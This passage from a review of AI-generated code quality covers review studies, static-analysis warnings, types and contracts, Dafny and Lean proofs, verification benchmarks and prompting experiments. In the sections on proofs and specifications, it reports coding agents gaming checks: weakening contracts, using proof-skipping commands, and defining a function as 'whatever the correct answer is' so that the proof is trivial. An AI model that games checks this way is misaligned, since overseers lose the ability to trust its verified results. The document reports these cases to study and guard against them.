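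The detailed comparison covers only C++. Reviewers opened 1.92 times as many blocking threads (discussions the author must resolve before submitting the code) on AI-written changes as on human ones. AI-written changes also received 1.39 times as many comments and took 1.19 times as long to merge. Once merged, they were slightly less likely than human changes to be undone.

The figure of 1.92 doesn't account for the size of the changes. The median AI-written change touched 89 lines and the median human one 33, so the AI-written changes were about 2.7 times as large. Per line, they may well have drawn fewer blocking threads than human changes. Reviewers still had more work per AI-written change, but that may be due more to the size of the changes than to unidiomatic code.

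The company's static analysers give a more specific picture. This table shows how often some kinds of warning occurred in AI-written code relative to human code, after adjusting for the number of lines:

| Kind of warning | AI rate / human rate |
|---|---|
| Naming and local documentation | 0.80 |
| Outdated language idioms | 0.82 |
| Violations of policy | 0.91 |
| Interfaces and coupling | 1.15 |
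| Unnecessary copying and memory allocation | 1.39 |
| Deprecated or obsolete functions | 1.41 |

AI-written code did better than human code on naming, up-to-date language idioms and the policies an analyser can check. It called obsolete functions more often, probably because old public code contains many calls to functions programmers have since abandoned. The "interfaces and coupling" warnings are less serious than they sound, because nearly all came from two checks on header files, which C++ programs use to share declarations.

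Reuse was a clearer weakness. The AI-written code contained about twice as many loops as human code and made fewer calls to the C++ standard library. The paper's text puts the reduction in calls at 30–40%, but one of its tables gives a ratio of about 0.4, which would be a 60% reduction. Library functions are often faster than handwritten loops. Over the year, computing costs rose by about 31% for functions written mostly by AI and 25% for those written mostly by people.

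Tran and colleagues suggest that the models knew too little about the company's code. In LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), Annie Vella, an engineer at Westpac New Zealand, says it is hard for an agent to know where to look when a system has many separate parts. She says human engineers also rewrite utilities they don't know exist, but they can talk to each other.

This would explain why a model fails to call a company's private helper functions, but not why it avoids the standard library, which is public and which any current model can use well. Part of the reason may be that the study combined agents with older autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few lines and might finish a loop the programmer had begun. The data don't identify the models, so Tran and colleagues couldn't check whether the newer ones showed the same pattern.

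They ran a small experiment on whether a coding agent could avoid these faults. They chose 50 functions that each had at least one warning about efficiency, removed the bodies, and had the agent write them again. The new versions averaged 1.26 warnings and the originals 1.28, so the agent only matched code that was unusually inefficient to begin with. When they named the specific faults in the prompt, the average fell only to 1.12.

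## Correct by design: types, contracts and proofs

Tests show what a program does on the inputs tested, but an attacker will try others. Kadam cites BaxBench, a security benchmark in which exploits worked on around half of the functionally correct server programs that each model wrote. Code that is correct by design is structured so that a particular error is impossible on any input.

Dijkstra wanted programmers to work this way routinely. In a 1971 paper that *Correct by construction* (2018) quotes, he warned that anyone who leaves the proof until the program is complete can expect severe trouble. A year later, in *The Humble Programmer*, he advised programmers to "let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand". The programmer first asks what a convincing proof would look like, then writes a program to fit it. Dijkstra later set out a calculus for deriving programs in *Guarded commands.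 non-determinacy and a calculus for the derivation of programs*.

Dijkstra thought that a programming language could enforce some good habits, such as avoiding jumps from one place in the code to another. He thought that enforcing other rules, such as never writing a loop without proving that it ends, would require an automatic theorem prover, and he had no evidence that one could exist. He therefore left those rules to the programmer's self-discipline. Today software can check such proofs and language models can write them, so following the rules takes much less effort.

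Programmers can build correctness in with types, contracts or proofs. Types take the least effort and exclude the fewest errors. Proofs take the most effort, but they can exclude almost any precisely defined error.

### Eight combinations or three states

Suppose a program keeps a connection to a server. While connecting, it needs to know when it started, so that it can give up after a while. Once connected, it needs the session. If the attempt fails, it needs the error message. An obvious design in Rust, a language with strict types, is a record with three optional fields:

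```rust
struct Connection {
    started_at: Option<Instant>,
    session: Option<Session>,
    error: Option<String>,
}
```

Each field can be present or absent, so the record allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Only the three with exactly one field present make sense. The other five include a connection with both a session and an error, which every function that receives a connection has to handle. One function might check the session first and send data, while another checks the error first and reports a failure.

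This type allows only the three valid states:

```rust
enum Connection {
    Connecting { started_at: Instant },
    Connected { session: Session },
    Failed { error: String },
}
```

A program that creates a connection with both a session and an error no longer compiles. If a programmer later adds a fourth state, the compiler flags every function that branches on the state but doesn't handle the new one, unless the function has a catch-all case.

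Both definitions take five lines, but the stricter one saves code elsewhere because no function needs to check for the five impossible combinations. Such checks would add to the needless error handling that programmers complain about in generated code. The type can't guarantee that the session is still open on the server, or that the program stored the right session.

There is only indirect evidence on whether models choose such types without being told, and it isn't encouraging. GitClear found that error masking was increasing, and in the study by Patel and colleagues, agents' code sometimes continued with an empty value where human code stopped. Both habits are consistent with a style that tolerates invalid states instead of ruling them out. Records with many optional fields are also common in public code, so pretraining probably favours them, and a programmer who wants the stricter type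 should ask for it.

### Rejecting tokens that break the types

Type-constrained decoding prevents type errors while the model is writing code, whereas a compiler normally finds them afterwards. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), software called a completion engine checks each token the model proposes. If the partial program could no longer be completed into a well-typed one, the engine discards the token and the model samples another.

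An ordinary type checker can't do this because it works only on finished programs. Suppose a TypeScript function must return a number, `count` is a number, and the model has written `return count.` so far. The engine can reject `toUpperCase`, which numbers don't have. But it must allow `toString`, even though that returns text, because the model might continue with `count.toString().length`, which is a number. The researchers therefore combined an automaton that tracks partial programs with a search for the types that a partial expression could still reach.

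The result compiles, but it may not be the program that the model would otherwise have preferred. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) defines a programming language as the set of strings that are valid programs. There are two ways to stay inside that set, and they can give very different results. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, while all those after B are. If we sample whole programs and throw away the invalid ones, the surviving probabilities are

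- A: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- B: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

so about 92% of the remaining programs start with B. A decoder that checks one token at a time still starts with A in 90% of cases, because A can lead to a valid program. It then forces the model down a path that the model's own probabilities made very unlikely.

Type-constrained decoding also needs software that can step in between tokens, so it mainly suits people who run a model themselves. A coding agent can get much of the benefit by compiling its code and reading the errors. Both methods enforce whatever types the model has chosen, even poor ones. Neither would reject the record with three optional fields, because all eight combinations are well typed.

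### What a contract must not leave out

Types can't easily express how a function's result depends on its input. A contract can. It consists of preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which the function guarantees afterwards. For a function that returns the maximum of an array, the contract is:

- Before: the array has at least one element.
- After: the result is at least as large as every element.
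- After: the result is in the array.

The last line of the contract is necessary, even though it looks almost too obvious to write down. Consider a function that starts with 0, goes through the array and keeps the larger number each time. For [5, 3, 7] it correctly returns 7. For [−5, −3] it wrongly returns 0, which is at least as large as every element but is not in the array. Without the last line, this program would satisfy the contract, and tests that use only positive numbers would not catch the error either.

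The same gap can arise in real software. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal contracts for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, the plotting library matplotlib cuts off parts of some histograms because it calculates the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The contract requires every point to lie within the plot's bounding box and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a box a thousand times too large would satisfy the contract, and the histogram would shrink to a dot.

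A specification with a reassuring name can also be too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the postcondition for a maximum function is called `MaxCorrect` but requires only that the result isn't negative, so a function that always returns 0 satisfies it.

Some languages check contracts while the program runs and stop it when one fails, which catches an error only when it happens. A proof shows in advance that a function satisfies its contract on every permitted input.

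### How a model writes a proof

Dafny is a programming language with contracts and a proof checker built in. Here is the maximum function with everything Dafny needs:

```dafny
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> m >= a[i]
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> m >= a[j]
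  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the contract, and the three `invariant` lines are the proof. An invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. Under these invariants, `m` is in the sequence and is at least as large as every element checked so far. When the loop ends, it has checked the whole sequence, so the invariants imply the contract.

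A model might arrive at this version as follows:

1. It writes the contract from the programmer's request, or receives it ready-made.
2. It writes the loop, but starts with `m := 0` and leaves out the invariants.
3. Dafny turns the program into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which tries to prove them. It reports that it can't prove the two `ensures` lines.
4. The agent's software adds this message to the model's text, and the model adds invariants.
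5. Dafny now reports that `m in a` may be false when the loop starts, since 0 may not be in the sequence.
6. The model changes the first line to `m := a[0]`, starts the loop at the next element, and Dafny accepts the program.

The proof was incomplete at step 3, but Dafny found a real bug at step 5. The agent has to distinguish between such cases because a solver can fail to prove a true statement.

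A model can also easily cheat by weakening the contract. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with safeguards against this. Before running Dafny, the software checks that every line of the original contract is still there and that the program doesn't use `assume` or other commands that skip a proof. A second model then checks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a term in the contract so that it is always true. The agent gets up to 20 attempts and keeps a summary of lessons from the failed ones.

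Verus does for Rust what Dafny does for its own language. A Lean proof, by contrast, is a complete chain of reasoning, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that Lean's approach suits AI better, because Lean shows what remains to prove after each step while a solver gives only a pass or a fail. This understates the feedback solvers give, since Dafny reports which condition failed and where. Still, anyone can recheck a Lean proof without trusting a large solver.

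*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that translates a Rust program and its contract into Lean, where the contract becomes a theorem for an agent to prove. In one example, the program reverses the digits of a whole number. Claude Opus 5.5 found the key invariant, that finishing the reversal from the current point in the loop always gives the expected answer. It needed about two minutes, three official checks and 150 lines of Lean for this short loop.

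### Success rates from 2025 to October 2026

Results from 2025 already look dated. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 succeeded on 76.4% of a set of small tasks in Dafny but only 30.7% in Verus. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best single-attempt proof rate on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, was 4.9% when the benchmark came out in 2025. In October 2026 the paper's system, in which Claude Fable 5 could split a proof among many copies of itself, proved or disproved the statements in all 189 tasks.

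The results in the table are from 2026 and aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, the number of attempts and the help given to the models all differ. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) has the largest tasks, which are small repositories with several modules. *VeriContest* (2026) consists of competition problems.

| Published | Tasks | The model had to write | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
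| May | *VeriContest*, 1,006 problems | Specification, Rust code and Verus proof | Best of ten models | 6.76% |
| June | Breen and colleagues, 250 competition problems | Dafny code and proof | AxDafny, 20 attempts | 56.4% |
| August | Ye and colleagues, 43 repositories | Lean code and proofs | GPT-5.5, very high effort | 63% (27 of 43) |
| October | *VeriContest* problems, 1,007 | Lean proof | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% |
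| October | Ganguly and colleagues, 2,000 statements about Rust programs | Lean proof | Claude Fable 5 | 52.7% |

GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of Breen and colleagues' problems in a single attempt, while AxDafny solved 56.4%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of feedback, because twenty attempts would solve more problems than one even without feedback.

When *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) tested several smaller open models on plain descriptions of problems, most of them, including GPT-OSS 120B, didn't produce a single verified Dafny program. Gemma 4 31B was the exception, with a best rate of 54.55% in five attempts. One reason may be that models have few Dafny examples to learn from. Breen and colleagues searched GitHub in June and found about 400 million Python files but only 120,000 Dafny files.

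### Is writing the proof still the hard part?

In May, the best *VeriContest* scores were 97.51% for writing code from a description, 57.16% for writing the specification, but only 13.82% for writing the proof. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had proofs for every problem in the set. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof.

The test conditions had changed as well as the model. The models in the original test had one attempt and no tools, whereas Opus 5.5 could submit a proof up to 40 times, experiment in Lean between submissions and consult proofs it had already completed. To separate these effects, Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The newer model and the checker's feedback therefore both made a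 big difference, though Opus 5.5 may have seen the Verus proofs, which had been public since May. It could not have memorized Lean proofs of these problems, because none existed.

The researchers work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier and sells verification, so they have an interest in a perfect score. But Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so that interest can't have made a bad proof pass. The translation of the specifications is the weaker point. The researchers ran 658 of the 1,007 translations against *VeriContest*'s tests, which include wrong answers that a good specification must reject. For most of the rest, an agent reviewed either all the translations or a sample.

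Ganguly and colleagues' 52.7% seems to contradict this result, since they also translated competition solutions from Rust to Lean, and their system solved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. The statements to be proved probably matter more than their time limit of 30 minutes per statement, because nine in ten of Opus 5.5's proofs took less than nine minutes. Every *VeriContest* problem came with an expert-reviewed specification and a program known to satisfy it. A model wrote Ganguly and colleagues' statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false. Their statements may also be harder, and the two teams used different models.

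Larger programs pose difficulties that single functions don't. In Ye and colleagues' repositories, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of 43 repositories within 90 minutes. One unfinished repository models a piggy bank on a blockchain. All the agents proved the same 17 specifications about single operations, for instance that only the owner can smash the bank. They all failed on the same six, which concern every state the bank could reach after any series of operations. Proving those six requires an invariant for the whole system, which the agents didn't find.

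These agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which all have successors. GPT-5.5 was also the best model on *VeriContest* proofs in May, but Opus 5.5 completed all of them five months later, so the repository results may become outdated just as quickly.

For changes to real software, writing the specification now seems harder than proving the code against it. Ma and colleagues used three verifiers to test Claude Opus 4.8 on their 500 SWE-bench tasks. Without help, it passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. When it had to write its own specification first and prove its code against it, the rate stayed between 83.8% and 85.6%. When it received a correct specification, the rate rose to an average of 95.1%. Telling the model only which functions to change raised the rate to 88.2%, so that information accounts for only part of the gain.

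Only 56% of the specifications the model wrote itself passed an audit by other models. By far the most common fault was that a specification correctly described the functions it covered but left out others that the bug report also concerned. A proof against such a specification was valid but did not cover the omitted functions.

The correct specifications had an unfair advantage, because the agents that wrote them could see the maintainers' fix and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues checked that the specifications didn't give the fix away, but they still contain decisions that the bug report leaves open. A version in structured English raised the test score even more, to 97.8%, so the information apparently helped the model pass the tests, not the logical notation.

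### Software that agents have proved

Agents have also written verified software outside benchmarks. De Moura describes how Claude converted zlib, a compression library that countless programs use, from C to Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original:

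decompress(compress(data)) = data

*Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, March 2026) reports that ten agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with de Moura writing none of the code. The project has about 7,400 lines of Lean and 52 theorems, which cover memory safety and five ways of speeding up programs, among other things.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an independent check of the zlib conversion by a weekend of fuzzing, which means bombarding a program with malformed inputs until something breaks. After 105 million runs, Claude and its tools had found no memory errors in the Lean code, which is remarkable for a compression library. They did find two faults in code that the proofs, though sound, didn't cover. One was in the part that reads ZIP files, where a 156-byte file could crash the program by claiming to contain several exabytes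 of data. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on, where the same sort of file could trigger a memory error.

The compression theorem also has a gap, because it would hold even if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged. We know only from the tests and the code that Claude's version does compress.

### Who checks the specification?

A proof checker doesn't check whether a specification describes what people want, and a high acceptance rate can hide that there is hardly any specification. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 method of generating Dafny programs. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted ones had any postcondition. For the rest, Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but no general statement about the program's answers. The example in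 the prompt had no postcondition either, and Opus 4.7 mostly followed it, so models evidently can't be relied on to add contracts unless asked.

Requiring a specification helps but is not enough. Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a contract that refers to a separately written specification, yet 11.5% of its fully verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain the failures.

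Testing can expose a weak specification. *VeriContest* turns each postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers. For the maximum of the array [5, 3, 7], a sound contract accepts 7 and rejects 8. A contract that omits "the result is in the array" accepts both, which shows that it is too weak. Ma and colleagues similarly required that the specification reject the original, buggy code and most versions of the corrected code with small, deliberate changes.

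Proof attempts uncover a different kind of mistake. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it. This exposed 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories. Human reviewers had missed one pair of specifications that required a function both to accept and to reject the character "=". The method finds specifications that demand too much or contradict each other, but it misses those that demand too little, because they make the agent's proof easier.

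Sometimes an agent exploits the definitions instead. While Ye and colleagues were developing the benchmark, one agent had to write a function that finds the length of the shortest path through a network. For the proof, it defined the function as "whatever the correct answer is", and it attached a real algorithm for the computer to run. The proof was therefore trivial and did not cover the algorithm. The algorithm happened to match the reference on all 20,440 test networks, so testing would not have revealed the trick. The benchmark now bans the command that made it possible.

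Other models can do much of this checking, as they did for Ma and colleagues, but somebody still has to decide what the program is for. The maximum function's contract takes three lines, and a person can judge it without reading the loop. A payment system's specification may run to many pages, and de Moura points out that specifying a voting system or a medical device involves values as well as logic. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, where nobody has prepared a specification.

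### Is provable code elegant?

Code that is easy to prove correct is usually simple. In Ye and colleagues' tests, agents that could choose their own implementation sometimes replaced a handwritten sorting routine with the one in Lean's standard library, which already comes with proofs. The library version is shorter and clearer, and it is what an experienced programmer would use. With this freedom, Claude Sonnet 5 proved all 109 specifications for a linked-list library, compared with 81 when it had to use the original code.

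Simpler code can be too slow to use, however. Another repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original used the Hungarian algorithm, a fast but intricate method, in 409 lines. Three agents independently replaced it with 164 lines that try every possible assignment and keep the one with the lowest cost. The new version is much easier to understand because it does almost literally what the specification describes. But the specification didn't mention speed, and with 20 workers and 20 jobs there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, too many to check in a practical amount of time.

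Breen and colleagues ran 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems on the original competition tests. None gave a wrong answer, but only 38 passed, while 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. Translating Dafny into Python caused some of the delay, so the algorithms may be somewhat more efficient than these results suggest.

Proofs also add a great deal of text. The median GPT-5.5 solution in Ye and colleagues' tests had about 65 lines of implementation and 1,077 lines of proof, which scores very badly on description length. But a reader who trusts the checker can skip the proof, and often the implementation, and read only the specification. In Ousterhout's terms, a verified function with a short contract is a very deep module. Anyone who changes the code still has to deal with the proofs, because a small edit can invalidate them throughout the repository.

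The proofs themselves need good factoring. Across both kinds of test, agents completed a repository in 82 runs. In 80 of those, at least two specifications relied on the same helper theorem, and helper theorems typically made up over 70% of the proof text. Agents that tried to prove each specification separately tended to get stuck. Keeping each piece of logic in one place, which makes ordinary code easier to change, also seems to make large proofs possible.

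De Moura suggests a way to have both clarity and speed. The programmer and the model first write a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. The model then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. The 164-line version that tries every assignment would make a good specification for the Hungarian algorithm, but the proof would still be hard. When the agents had to work with the original 409 lines, they all proved the same 12 of 19 specifications and failed on the seven that depend on finding the best assignment.

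## Steering by instructions and examples

The easiest way to steer a model is to add text to its context. The text can come from the programmer's request, the agent's software or a file in the project.

The main options are these, with invented examples:

| What goes before the model | Example |
|---|---|
| A general request for quality | "Write clean, maintainable code." |
| A list of patterns to avoid | "No trivial wrappers. No variables that you use only once." |
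| A plan | "Before you write any code, list the functions you need." |
| Sample code | Two or three short functions in the style the team wants |
| A standing instruction file | "Format prices with `format_price`." |

Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether asking for better code works at all.

### A list of bad habits in SlopCodeBench

Orlanski and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on SlopCodeBench with three prompts. In the default prompt, they asked only for a program that meets the specification.

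The "anti-slop" prompt also told the agent to group related functions into files and not to write "god functions" (functions that do far too much). It then listed eight things to minimise: abnormal defensive checks, casts that bypass type checking, variables used only once, comments a human wouldn't add, trivial wrappers, heavy nesting, if/else ladders and "a ton of helper methods".

The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan, write the simple solution, make sure it covered every edge case and then refactor. It contained the same eight items but didn't mention god functions, so its results don't isolate the effect of planning.

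| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | All tests | New tests | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Default | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 26.0% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 23.5% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | 21.4% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Default | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 23.5% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 25.5% | $0.90 |
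| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | 25.0% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Default | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 28.1% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 24.0% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | 24.0% | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt lowered erosion (complexity concentrated in complex functions) and verbosity (wasteful or duplicated lines) on all three models. This short list of instructions made GPT-5.5's programs less eroded than the average human project in the same study (erosion of 0.21 against 0.34) and almost as concise (verbosity of 0.21 against 0.19).

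The programs may also have become less correct. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's program passed all the tests at 18 checkpoints instead of 29, a fall from 14.8% to 9.2%. One early mistake can make a program fail every later checkpoint of a problem, so a few problems could account for the 11 lost checkpoints, and each combination of model and prompt had only one run. GPT-5.3 Codex passed all the tests at as many checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt as without it, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the new tests. Still, some loss is likely, because across the three models and two prompts, the share of checkpoints where all the tests passed fell in five of the six comparisons and rose in none.

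Even with the prompts, quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. The decline can't be due to lost instructions, because the agent received the whole prompt again at every checkpoint.

The wording of the prompts may partly explain why the programs still decayed. Neither prompt mentions duplicated code, which caused almost all the growth in verbosity. From the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt also included an instruction to focus only on the new features, which discourages the agent from reorganising old code. But programs written with the plan-first prompt decayed too, even though that prompt called for refactoring every time.

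A better start still helps. If erosion rose at the benchmark's average rate of 0.026 per checkpoint, it would take about eleven checkpoints to go from 0.21 to 0.49, and the longest problem has only eight.

### A general request for quality

In October 2026, Kadam gave Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4 a general instruction that named the quality to aim for. Each model wrote its answer in a single call. Without the instruction, SonarQube found 21 to 29 maintainability issues per thousand lines of code. The instruction raised that rate by 4.0 to 7.1 across all four models and made the answers 9–14% longer. Asking for a plan first also raised the rate, by 1.2 to 8.0.

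Other measures barely changed. Differences in cognitive complexity were mostly within the margin of error. Opus 5.5, acting as a judge, gave higher marks to code written with the instruction or the plan in three of eight comparisons, but by at most 0.14 on a five-point scale. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, didn't confirm those gains. The instruction was therefore probably closer to useless than harmful.

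### Why the two experiments disagree

An obvious explanation is that Orlanski and colleagues named specific faults while Kadam's instruction was general. Velasco, Rodríguez-Cárdenas and colleagues compared both kinds of wording in *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* (ICSE 2026). They took real Python functions with known smells and used the model's token probabilities to score how likely it was to write the smelly part. They tested four prompts: the bare function, a request to complete the code, a description of an expert who writes clean code, and a list of smells to avoid along with good practices.

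Velasco and colleagues conclude that the list helped most, but their results show no overall advantage over the expert description. Of the ten smells they report for this comparison, the list made seven less likely and three more likely, while the expert description made eight less likely and two more likely. In a second test, telling the model to avoid three named smells lowered the median score for unused imports from 0.52 to 0.23, but the score for a missing line break at the end of a file fell only from 0.76 to 0.72.

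These scores came from CodeLlama-7B, a small 2023 model that was not trained to follow instructions, so they are weak evidence about current agents. Newer evidence that specific wording helps isn't strong either, since naming the exact efficiency faults made little difference in Tran and colleagues' C++ experiment.

Task size could matter too. SlopCodeBench's agents build whole programs, where an instruction can prevent a 240-line `main` function. Kadam's maintainability tasks are much smaller, so there is less structure to improve. But prompts have improved single functions in another study. CodePromptEval, a set of 7,072 prompts, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral on complete functions. According to Kadam's review, telling the model to act as a developer who "follows best coding practices for maintainability" reduced both complexity and Pylint's smell count, but also slightly reduced correctness.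 Kadam's own experiment also used a general instruction and single functions, yet had the opposite result.

The anti-slop prompt also comes close to describing the metrics. It bans god functions, which raise erosion, and discourages single-use variables, which raise verbosity. An agent that obeys will score better whether or not a maintainer would prefer the result. The prompt does discourage the easiest way to game the metrics, splitting everything into tiny helpers, but Orlanski and colleagues report no human ratings that could show whether maintainers prefer the prompted code. This overlap would explain much of the improvement in SlopCodeBench, but not the rise in issues in Kadam's test.

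The two baselines also differ. SlopCodeBench's default prompt gives the agent no reason to consider style. Kadam's baseline already included the benchmark's own requirement, such as a rule about naming, length or comments, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a second, vaguer request to a specific one. Extra requests can interfere with each other. On RACE, one of the benchmarks Kadam used, almost all models given five requirements at once produced hardly any programs that were correct and met every requirement.

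The most convincing explanation for the rise in issues is that a request for quality is more likely than the anti-slop prompt to make a model add things, such as input checks, comments and extra functions, and the added code has its own issues. The anti-slop prompt mostly tells the agent what to leave out. Kadam's longer answers fit this explanation, although we don't know what the extra lines contained. An earlier experiment tested both kinds of request on the same program.

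### Rules, sample code and a request to improve

In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a command-line tool that checks data files and calculates statistics from them. The 160 sessions were divided equally among four conditions: no guidance, a set of rules, two short sample functions, or both. The rules asked for no defensive coding unless required, no docstrings (descriptions at the top of a function) unless the purpose was unclear, and "the minimum code that works". In a second turn, the model had to improve its own program's readability, maintainability and error handling.

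| Guidance | Tokens, first version | Tokens added in second turn | Growth | Functions per file, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,560 | 266 | 10% | 3.2 |
| Sample code | 2,036 | 268 | 13% | 4.4 |
| Rules | 1,113 | 175 | 16% | 2.0 |
| Rules and sample code | 759 | 126 | 17% | 2.2 |

Asking for improvements made programs longer in every condition. Without guidance they grew by 10%, close to the 9–14% that Kadam found with a different model and task. Part of the growth was legitimate, since Bohr had asked for error handling, but the number of functions also rose. The rules, which specified what to leave out, more than halved the length of the first version.

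Sample code alone shortened programs by only 20%. It also increased the number of functions, probably because the model copied the small functions in the samples. Combined with the rules, however, the samples made programs almost a third shorter than the rules alone did. A rule such as "minimum code" doesn't specify how far to go, but a sample can show it.

Bohr concludes that rules keep controlling length as a program grows, while samples affect only the first version. This is true when growth is measured in tokens, since programs written under the rules grew least, but they grew most as a percentage. The larger percentage isn't necessarily a failure, because adequate error handling may take about the same amount of code in a short program as in a long one. The programs that began short also stayed short, and after the second turn those written with both rules and samples were still 69%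 shorter than those written with no guidance.

The results come from one small task and a model that is now old. The functional test was also very easy. It ran each program on one valid five-row file and required only that the program produce some statistics, and 317 of 320 programs passed. A program that didn't check for damaged files would still pass, so the test can't show whether the rules removed anything useful.

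A prompt that asks for short code may also need to ask for good structure. The rules reduced the number of functions per file from 3.2 to 2.0, and the share of functions and classes with a docstring from nearly all to 38%. A team that wants code to be short, sensibly divided and documented where necessary should ask for all three.

The examples in a prompt can also be pairs of inputs and outputs. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) explains that CodePromptEval used two such pairs to illustrate what the function should do. Kadam reports that these examples were among the best ways to raise correctness but increased the number of code smells. A plausible reason is that they specify what the code should compute but not how it should look.

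### Details that make the code correct

Supplying missing facts seems to improve correctness more than asking for good code does. In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) looked for the facts that matter most. They took Python tasks that a model had failed in all ten attempts and showed it the test errors until its code passed, for up to five rounds. GPT-4o mini, for instance, failed 553 of 1,678 tasks in every attempt, then solved 229 of them with this feedback. The model then rewrote the original prompt so that it would lead to working code without test feedback. The researchers compared the rewritten prompts that succeeded with the originals.

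They sorted the additions into ten guidelines. The new prompts included input and output formats, preconditions and postconditions, examples, and clarifications of ambiguities. Much of this amounts to writing a contract in English. This fits the result of Ma and colleagues, whose agent did best on SWE-bench tasks when given a correct specification in structured English.

All four models in this study are old, and stronger ones probably get more of these details right. The prompts were also rewritten after the model had received the test errors and a working solution, which a programmer writing a prompt doesn't usually have. But no model can infer a requirement when several choices are reasonable. In the online shop's function, the average for a day without orders could be 0, an empty value or an error, and only the shop's owner knows which it should be.

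Midolo and colleagues surveyed 50 practitioners, many of whom already specified formats and conditions. The practitioners used examples of inputs and outputs less often, though they considered them particularly useful.

A general request is a poor substitute for such details. Kadam's quality instruction was too erratic in its effects to rely on for security. It lowered the share of programs that were both working and secure by 1 to 9 points on three of the four models, and raised it by 11 points on the fourth.

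### Do instruction files help?

A standing instruction file saves a team from repeating its instructions. Many agents read AGENTS.md, while Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of the two in the main folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. Of the 2,388 repositories with both, 1,540 used CLAUDE.md only to point to AGENTS.md.

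*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) describes the best-known trial of these files, in which Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents SWE-bench tasks and tasks from repositories whose developers had written such files. The files generally lowered the success rate and raised costs by more than 20%. The agents followed the instructions closely, so they explored more of the repository, opened more files and ran more tests. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what the agent needs for its tasks.

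This trial measured whether the code worked, not whether it suited the project. An agent that follows a file's instructions to reuse existing helpers and update the documentation will use more tokens on work that a maintainer wants but the tests don't check. The trial also didn't separate useful instructions from useless ones, so although it's a good reason to keep files short, it's a weak reason to omit them.

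The many recommendations for writing these files have little evidence behind them. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a recommendation to keep CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines and Anthropic's advice to place instructions near the end of a long prompt. When the study appeared in May, no controlled comparison that varied one feature at a time had confirmed either.

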